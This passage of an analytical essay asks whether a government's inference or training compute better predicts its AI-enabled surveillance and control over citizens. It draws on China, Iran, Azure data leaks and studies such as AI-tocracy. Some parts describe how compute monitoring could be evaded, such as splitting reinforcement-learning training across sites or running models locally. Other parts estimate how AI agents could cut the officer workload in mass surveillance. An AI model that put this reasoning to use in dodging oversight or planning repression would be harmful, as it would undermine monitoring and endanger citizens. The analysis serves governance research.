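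The most conspicuous figure in the case measured storage rather than computing. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* reports that leaked documents mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, although it was unclear whether all of it belonged to the unit in question. That much storage could hold about 400 million hours of phone calls at ordinary telephone quality.

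The computing needed to process the calls could have been tiny by comparison. The Guardian reported that the system captured millions of calls a day. Suppose it captured 3 million, lasting three minutes each, and one H100 can transcribe 100 hours of speech in an hour:

- 3 million calls × 3 minutes = 150,000 hours of speech per day
- 150,000 ÷ (100 × 24) = about 63 H100s

A search for unusual chip use would probably have missed 63 chips in one of the world's largest clouds, but thousands of terabytes of data in a defence ministry's account are easier to notice.

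Cutting off a customer is also harder than identifying one. The Israeli military has hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft declined to say how it would keep the military from moving the work to one of them, SecurityWeek reports.

Billing records also cover only rented computers. The police contracts and the school in Yanqi involved hardware that the buyer would own and keep on site, so no cloud company would have billed for the computing. In China, where the law makes internet companies censor their own users, a company's records might show its own moderation department as the customer. And a government can order cloud companies on its territory to keep their records secret. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of 20 ways to oversee inference, similarly concludes that commercial platforms already produce many useful records, but that these cover much less when the operator runs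 models locally or refuses to cooperate.

The records would be most useful for monitoring governments that have few good chips of their own and rent them from a foreign cloud. These governments depend on a company that can see how much they use and may be subject to another country's courts. However, they could do much of their routine surveillance on a few hundred cheap chips at home, so they would probably need the foreign cloud mainly for larger jobs, such as running a general model on footage from many cameras.

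### When training looks like inference

The electrical difference between training and inference may fade as developers use more reinforcement learning, because the model writes trial answers during this training, which is a form of inference. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded three kinds of training, but not reinforcement learning, and Kimpson and colleagues simulated only training in which all the chips work in step.

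Suppose a developer's chips repeatedly spend 17 minutes writing answers and then three minutes updating the model. A five-minute recording that starts at a random moment has a 60 per cent chance of containing no update. An inspector who watched for a day would see 72 rounds of updates, so longer monitoring could reveal the training as long as all the work happens in one place.

Training would be harder to detect if the developer used separate sites. Ansari notes that classifiers become less accurate when developers spread training over several cloud providers. With reinforcement learning, one data centre could write the answers and send them to another, which would make all the updates to the model. The first would never show signs of training, however long an inspector watched, because its chips would only run the model. An analyst who relied on power measurements would count the whole first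 site as inference and could overestimate how much computing a country was using to serve or watch its people.

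## What has limited AI-based control in practice, and which quantity predicts it?

An accurate measure of a government's inference compute would help predict its control over people only if a shortage of compute were limiting that control. Surveillance also takes data, a good enough model, and people able and willing to act on the results.

### A bottleneck model

One way to measure control is to count how many cases a government can follow from the first record to a decision in a day. A simple formula for this is:

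cases per day = min(data, model quality, inference, people)

Each term is the number of cases that one input could support if the others were unlimited. Suppose a city's police have usable records on 1 million residents. Their AI model works in the language that 800,000 of them speak, their chips could analyse records on 5 million people a day, and their officers can follow up 2,000 cases a day. Officers are the binding constraint, so the police can handle 2,000 cases a day. That total would double if the number of officers doubled, but adding chips would not change it.

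In practice, one input can partly replace another, so the limits are less rigid than the formula implies. A better model, for example, raises fewer false alarms, which leaves officers more time for real ones. But the formula still shows how inference compute could be essential for control and yet predict it badly. If most governments have more compute than their officers can use, differences in compute won't explain why some governments have more control than others.

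### A hundred thousand false alarms

Suppose a country's cameras compare 100 million faces a day with a watchlist, and the system wrongly reports a match for 0.1 per cent of them. Two officers spend half an hour on each false alarm.

- 100 million checks × 0.001 = 100,000 false alarms per day
- 100,000 × 1 officer-hour ÷ 8 hours = 12,500 officers

With the small vision model from the earlier camera example, a single H100 could do all 100 million checks in about 42 minutes.

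China could assign 12,500 officers to handle the false alarms. In *'The Sentinel State'* (Kuo, 2024), an interview in The Diplomat, the political scientist Minxin Pei says the country has about 2 million uniformed police. The false alarms would occupy 0.6 per cent of them, or an eighth of the roughly 100,000 agents in the police's domestic security branch.

However, 100 million checks a day is only one for every 14 people in China. If cameras checked all 1.4 billion people ten times a day, four H100s could still do the checks, but following up the 14 million daily false alarms would occupy 1.75 million officers, nearly the whole police force.

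The amount of police work depends heavily on what officers must do for each alarm. If an officer at a desk can dismiss a false match by comparing two photographs for 30 seconds, 14 million alarms would take about 14,600 officers. The police could reduce the number of alarms by requiring a closer match, but they would then miss more of the people they were looking for. The 0.1 per cent rate is also an assumption, and actual rates vary with the light, the camera and the length of the watchlist. Under any of these assumptions, the state would run out of officers long before it ran out of chips.

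### The people behind the cameras

Pei's research suggests that China's surveillance depends much more on people than on computing. He told China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, that labour and organisation are its backbone. He estimates from county government yearbooks that 0.7 to 1.1 per cent of the population, or 9.8 million to 15.4 million people, act as informants, mostly without pay. Two mass surveillance programmes list 7.3 million to 12.7 million people to watch. That is a little more than one informant per listed person, not counting the specialised informants whom the police recruit themselves.

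Local officials and informants do most of the checking on where these people are. Around sensitive dates, such as the annual session of the national legislature, the authorities may assign five people to watch one important target. Pei thinks the system works fairly well because the lists are short. An economic slump that drove another 1 per cent of the population into protest could overwhelm the system.

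The Chinese Communist Party can recruit so many helpers because it has branches in companies, universities and neighbourhoods. This also lets it keep the secret police small. East Germany's Stasi employed 91,000 full-time officers, about 0.6 per cent of the population, and Pei calculates that the same ratio in China would mean 8.4 million officers.

Pei's figures are rough because he extrapolates from the counties that published them. His sources may also understate the importance of technology, because yearbooks can include the number of informants in a county, but the technical details of the surveillance systems are, as he notes, highly classified.

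### Why more computing may not find dissidents

Police who have a photograph of a suspect can check whether a face matches it. It is much harder to pick out future dissidents among people who have done nothing yet. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, argue that this second task will defeat even very accurate systems, because dissidents are so rare. The share of flagged people who are real threats to the regime is:

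share = p × s ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of the population who are threats, s is the share of threats the system catches, and f is the share of everyone else it flags. In one of the article's examples, the system is 99 per cent accurate and one person in 10,000 is a threat. Among a million people, it would catch 99 of the 100 threats but also flag 9,999 innocent people, so about 1 per cent of those flagged would be threats. For half of them to be threats, the system could flag only about one innocent person in 10,000.

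A government that lowers the threshold at which its system flags people misses fewer opponents but angers more innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". They believe it will persist as computing improves, because people learn to avoid whatever the system flags, and local officials and vendors have reasons to distort the data.

Eddie Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* describes another data problem. People who fear punishment hide their opinions, so a repressive government has fewer useful examples to train on. According to an abstract of the research in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), Yang tested this with an AI experiment and data on Chinese censorship. The AI censored less accurately where past censorship and repression had been greater. Accuracy fell most in crises, when people start to reveal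 their real opinions, and adding more data did not easily solve the problem.

The historical cases that Anastasopoulos and Lian use are less convincing than the arithmetic. During the pandemic, China's health-code app gave each person a green, yellow or red status that decided whether they could travel. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to stop them from travelling to a protest. The episode later discredited the system, but it wasn't a prediction error, because the officials already knew whom they wanted to stop.

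Iran is a better example of the limits of surveillance. The government installed cameras to detect women who broke hijab rules, but many women kept breaking them. In January 2026, millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Even with its cameras, the regime still needed people who were willing to shoot.

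### What the argument leaves out

A system that is wrong about 99 per cent of the people it flags can still be useful to a dictator. In the example above, it narrows the search from a million people to about 10,000 and misses only one of the 100 real threats. A government with enough informants could investigate the 10,000. One prepared to detain people on suspicion might not investigate at all, as the mass detentions in Xinjiang suggest. False alarms make such a government more unpopular but don't necessarily stop it from detaining people.

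AI agents could also use inference compute to do some of the checking. If an agent investigated the 100,000 daily false alarms from the camera example, each would take between 70,000 and 1.2 million tokens, based on the earlier estimates for an agent working on a permit file.

- 100,000 cases × 70,000 tokens ÷ 40 million tokens per H100-equivalent = 175 H100-equivalents
- 100,000 cases × 1.2 million tokens ÷ 40 million = 3,000 H100-equivalents

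If the agents correctly dismissed 95 per cent of the false alarms, the police would need 625 officers instead of 12,500. More computing could therefore ease the shortage of officers if the agents are good enough and have evidence to check. To check a face match, an agent could look at other photographs or the location of the suspect's phone. But there may be no record that shows whether a quiet citizen will join a protest next year, and an agent that reads the same ambiguous records for longer may just repeat the first model's mistake. Anastasopoulos and Lian are therefore probably right that computing can't solve the problem of predicting dissent, but too pessimistic about what it can do for identification.

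A deeper objection is that rulers could replace their human enforcers with AI. Truex quotes a version of this argument in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues instead that rulers who can see everything still rely on coercion, and that their enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey. Lian's argument fits the evidence so far, since people still do the coercing in both Iran and China.

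### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI surveillance works comes from *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). They combined 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost 3 million government contracts. They identified 28,023 contracts in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. They compared prefectures, the administrative level below provinces, from one quarter to the next.

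Unrest led security agencies to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, the agencies' AI purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, when Beraja and colleagues used only the variation in unrest that they could predict from the weather.

Unrest leads to AI purchases, so places with more AI could easily have more protest even if AI reduces it. To get around this, Beraja and colleagues looked at how prefectures responded to weather that makes unrest more likely, at times when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. The effect of such weather on unrest was about a quarter smaller in prefectures whose stock of earlier AI purchases was one standard deviation larger. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other non-security bodies made no clear difference, which suggests that the result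 wasn't just due to better-run local governments.

Where agencies had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, an increase of one standard deviation in the combined measure cut the weather's effect on unrest by more than half. Cameras alone didn't reduce unrest. The bottleneck formula would predict this, because footage and the software to analyse it are of little use without each other.

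Police departments also hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. AI therefore seems to have replaced some patrol work and created more work for people who review its output.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In the simplest analysis, the 95 per cent range for the reduction runs from almost nothing to about half. News reports can miss protests, and police who buy AI may also adopt other tactics that the data don't show. However, the result stayed about the same when Beraja and colleagues accounted for police hiring. They also caution that AI isn't the main reason for China's political stability.

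*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) cites the China Dissent Monitor's finding that public dissent in China has kept rising as digital surveillance has spread. Surveillance can weaken the effect of each shock even as total dissent rises, because unpaid wages, land seizures and other grievances can push the total up.

*AI-tocracy* counts contracts, so it can't show whether a prefecture with twice as many chips had twice as much control. But the contracts date from 2013 to 2019, before governments had capable language models, and were for facial recognition, which needs little compute to train or run. Police evidently made protest less likely without a frontier model.

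### What the cross-country data measure

Surveillance AI is now so common that having it reveals little about a government. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found it in use in 97 of 179 countries in his *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index* (2022).

| Type of AI surveillance | Countries using it |
|---|---|
| Facial recognition in public places | 78 |
| Smart policing, such as crime prediction | 69 |
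| Smart-city or safe-city platforms | 64 |
| Social media surveillance | 38 |

Feldstein's *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (2022) reports that 52 of the 97 countries were democracies. The index records whether a country has each type of system but doesn't distinguish legitimate uses from abuses.

Trade data give a better idea of who wants the technology and when. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250, followed by the United States with 215. Mature democracies averaged 18.2 import deals per country, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. But the latter group bought more than their imports of other advanced technology would suggest, and they were especially likely to buy from China.

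Autocracies and weak democracies bought more facial-recognition AI from China in years of domestic unrest, and their political institutions tended to deteriorate at the same time. Beraja and colleagues found no such pattern for other advanced technologies or among mature democracies. This doesn't prove that the imports caused the deterioration, since a government that feels threatened may both buy cameras and weaken the courts.

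Feldstein's *Digital Repression Index 2003-2022* (2023) gives each country one score for digital repression and another for its government's capacity to carry it out. His presentation *Measuring Digital Repression* (2023) lists North Korea, Turkmenistan, Eritrea, South Sudan, Iran and China as the most repressive countries in 2022. The first four aren't known to have any large AI data centres. The least repressive countries included Norway and Finland, where the 2023 cloud census found none of the Nvidia chips it covered.

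A country can be extremely repressive with hardly any AI compute, for instance by keeping most people off the internet. A simple comparison of compute and repression across countries would mostly show differences in wealth and political systems. Compute might still explain how much a government's control increases once it has the will, data and staff to use that compute.

### How to test the two predictors

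Neither Feldstein's indices nor the studies by Beraja and colleagues measure compute, so they can't show whether training or inference is the better predictor. A test could borrow the method of *AI-tocracy* and ask which kind of compute weakens the link between a shock, such as a jump in food prices, and later protests:

unrest = a × shock + b × (shock × inference) + c × (shock × training) + controls

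The coefficient a is the usual effect of the shock, while b and c measure how that effect changes with each kind of compute. A negative b would mean that inference compute helps a government contain unrest. The predictors could be the two indicators proposed earlier, tokens per person per day and the largest possible training run, both measured a year before the shock. The inference compute that the security services control should be a third predictor, entered the same way.

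This outcome is better than a repression score because it measures whether control works. A government that blocks more websites is trying harder, but perhaps because it is losing control. A fall in protest doesn't show that control works either, because people may protest less when their lives improve.

The control variables should include income, population, internet use, regime type, police numbers and earlier repression. Many of these could change how a country responds to a shock, so the analysis also has to let the shock's effect vary with them. Otherwise it might attribute the effect of a large police force to inference compute.

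Reverse causation is a serious problem for testing whether compute predicts control. Governments buy surveillance AI after unrest, which could make the technology look useless or even harmful to them. Repression can also reduce compute, because the United States restricts chip sales to some governments partly over human rights abuses. The test therefore needs changes in compute that are unrelated to a country's politics. These could come from data centres that foreign cloud companies built mainly because electricity was cheap, or from delivery delays that affected only some buyers of the same chips.

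The two kinds of compute would also be hard to separate, because the best training chips can run models too. If the correlation between the two measures were 0.95, the uncertainty around b and c would be about 3.2 times as large as if they were unrelated. Countries with many inference chips but few training chips, or the reverse, would be particularly informative. Researchers could estimate the equation for some countries using one predictor at a time, then compare which predictor gives smaller errors when predicting unrest in the others.

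The existing datasets end too early to test this. Feldstein's repression index stops in 2022 and the Chinese contract data in 2019, but the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025 alone. The most practical first step might be a study within China. Some police contracts list the chips to be supplied, so researchers could add up the computing power that each prefecture's security agencies bought. They could then check whether it reduces unrest more than the same amount of computing power in local hospitals and universities. This wouldn't test training compute, since prefectures rarely train large models, but it would show whether additional inference compute still reduces unrest.

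Coups are too rare for a similar test, and national compute totals don't show which faction controls a model. Researchers could instead run an experiment, giving teams different models and amounts of inference compute, asking each team to run a simulated ministry, and counting how many human helpers it needs.

### Four governments, four bottlenecks

The bottleneck formula suggests that no single measure of compute will predict control for every kind of government. The table shows how each measure could help predict it.

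| Case | Binding constraint | National inference capacity | Security services' inference capacity | Training capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | People to check and act on alerts | Weak predictor | Useful for video and agents | Weak predictor |
| Middle-income autocracy that imports its systems | Skilled staff and systems that work together | Almost no information | Useful only at very low levels | Almost no information |
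| Consolidated democracy with ample compute | Legal access to data, and officials' willingness | Shows what could happen if the limits failed | Useful as a warning sign | Weak predictor |
| Faction in office for weeks | People who will obey it | Almost no information | Useful if the faction commands it | Useful if it gives the faction exclusive access |

China has an enormous amount of data and enough chips for routine surveillance. It is mainly a shortage of people that limits its ability to follow known targets. Unreliable data may be the greater obstacle to predicting dissent, because citizens hide their opinions and officials distort reports. A larger national chip stock wouldn't directly solve either problem.

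That could change if agents took over the work of investigators. Suppose agents did the equivalent of a full human working day of research, every day, on each of 10 million people listed by the police. At 0.8 million to 8 million tokens per person per day, this would take 200,000 to 2 million H100-equivalents, or between a tenth and all of China's estimated stock. Inference compute would then become the binding constraint, and the amount available to the security services would predict how many people they could investigate this closely, though police would still have to act on what the agents found.

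For autocracies that import surveillance systems, the more basic problem is usually getting them to work. Feldstein attributes disappointing results in several countries to a lack of capacity and expertise and to systems that don't work together. Lahore in Pakistan installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, but crime in the surrounding province stayed level or rose over the next several years. At the ratio of chips to cameras in the Hikvision police contract, those cameras would need only about 20 H100-equivalents. Crime is a poor measure of political control, though, because cameras that don't deter thieves might still help police find protesters. People Feldstein interviewed in the Philippines described the government's Chinese surveillance technology as largely "security theater", meant to intimidate.

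Researchers disagree about how much such governments gain. Pei thinks Chinese equipment would bring them a real improvement but not China's level of control, because they can't import the Communist Party's organisation. Carrozza and colleagues worry that ready-made systems give aspiring autocrats capabilities that would otherwise take decades to build. Both could be right, since Pei compares these countries with China and Carrozza and colleagues compare them with their own past. The number of working cameras and of officers trained to use them would probably predict control better than compute. The country's training capacity would predict almost nothing, because its suppliers train the models abroad.

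A consolidated democracy may have more compute than any autocracy and still use little of it to control its citizens. Its police can't lawfully collect or combine much of the data this would require, and officials may refuse to break the law. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Nikolay Glukhin, a Russian activist whom the Moscow metro's surveillance system had identified after a solo protest. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the ruling makes mass facial recognition without strict legal safeguards a violation of privacy and sets a precedent for the court's member states.

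Governments can sometimes get around these limits. Barez and colleagues argue that they do so by appealing to national security, and cite the exemption for it in the EU's AI Act. Private companies can also collect data that the police would find hard to collect themselves. Amazon's Ring, which makes doorbell cameras, had partnerships with more than 1,300 American police departments before it paused its portal for police requests in 2024.

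In a democracy, national inference capacity is therefore a poor predictor of control now, but it could help predict how quickly control might grow if courts and officials stopped resisting, because the chips would already be there. An unexplained increase in the computing power that the security services own or rent would be a more specific warning, although they could do a lot of damage with too few chips for anyone to notice.

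A faction that holds office for only a few weeks has no time to install cameras or link databases, so it has to take over existing systems and persuade the people who run them to obey. Suppose only 300 loyal supporters will help. At one hour per case and eight hours a day, they could check 2,400 of the 100,000 false alarms in the camera example. AI agents that dismissed 95 per cent of the alarms would leave 5,000, which is still too many for the supporters to check, but dismissing 99 per cent would leave a manageable 1,000.

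As in the permit example, a better model would help a faction more than a regime. An analyst couldn't detect this danger from national compute totals and would need to know who can use the newest models before release, who controls the chips inside the security services, and whether officers would follow the faction's orders. If the police and army obey, the faction may need little AI to stay in power for a few weeks. Even an excellent model can only identify people to arrest, so the faction would still need officers willing to arrest them.
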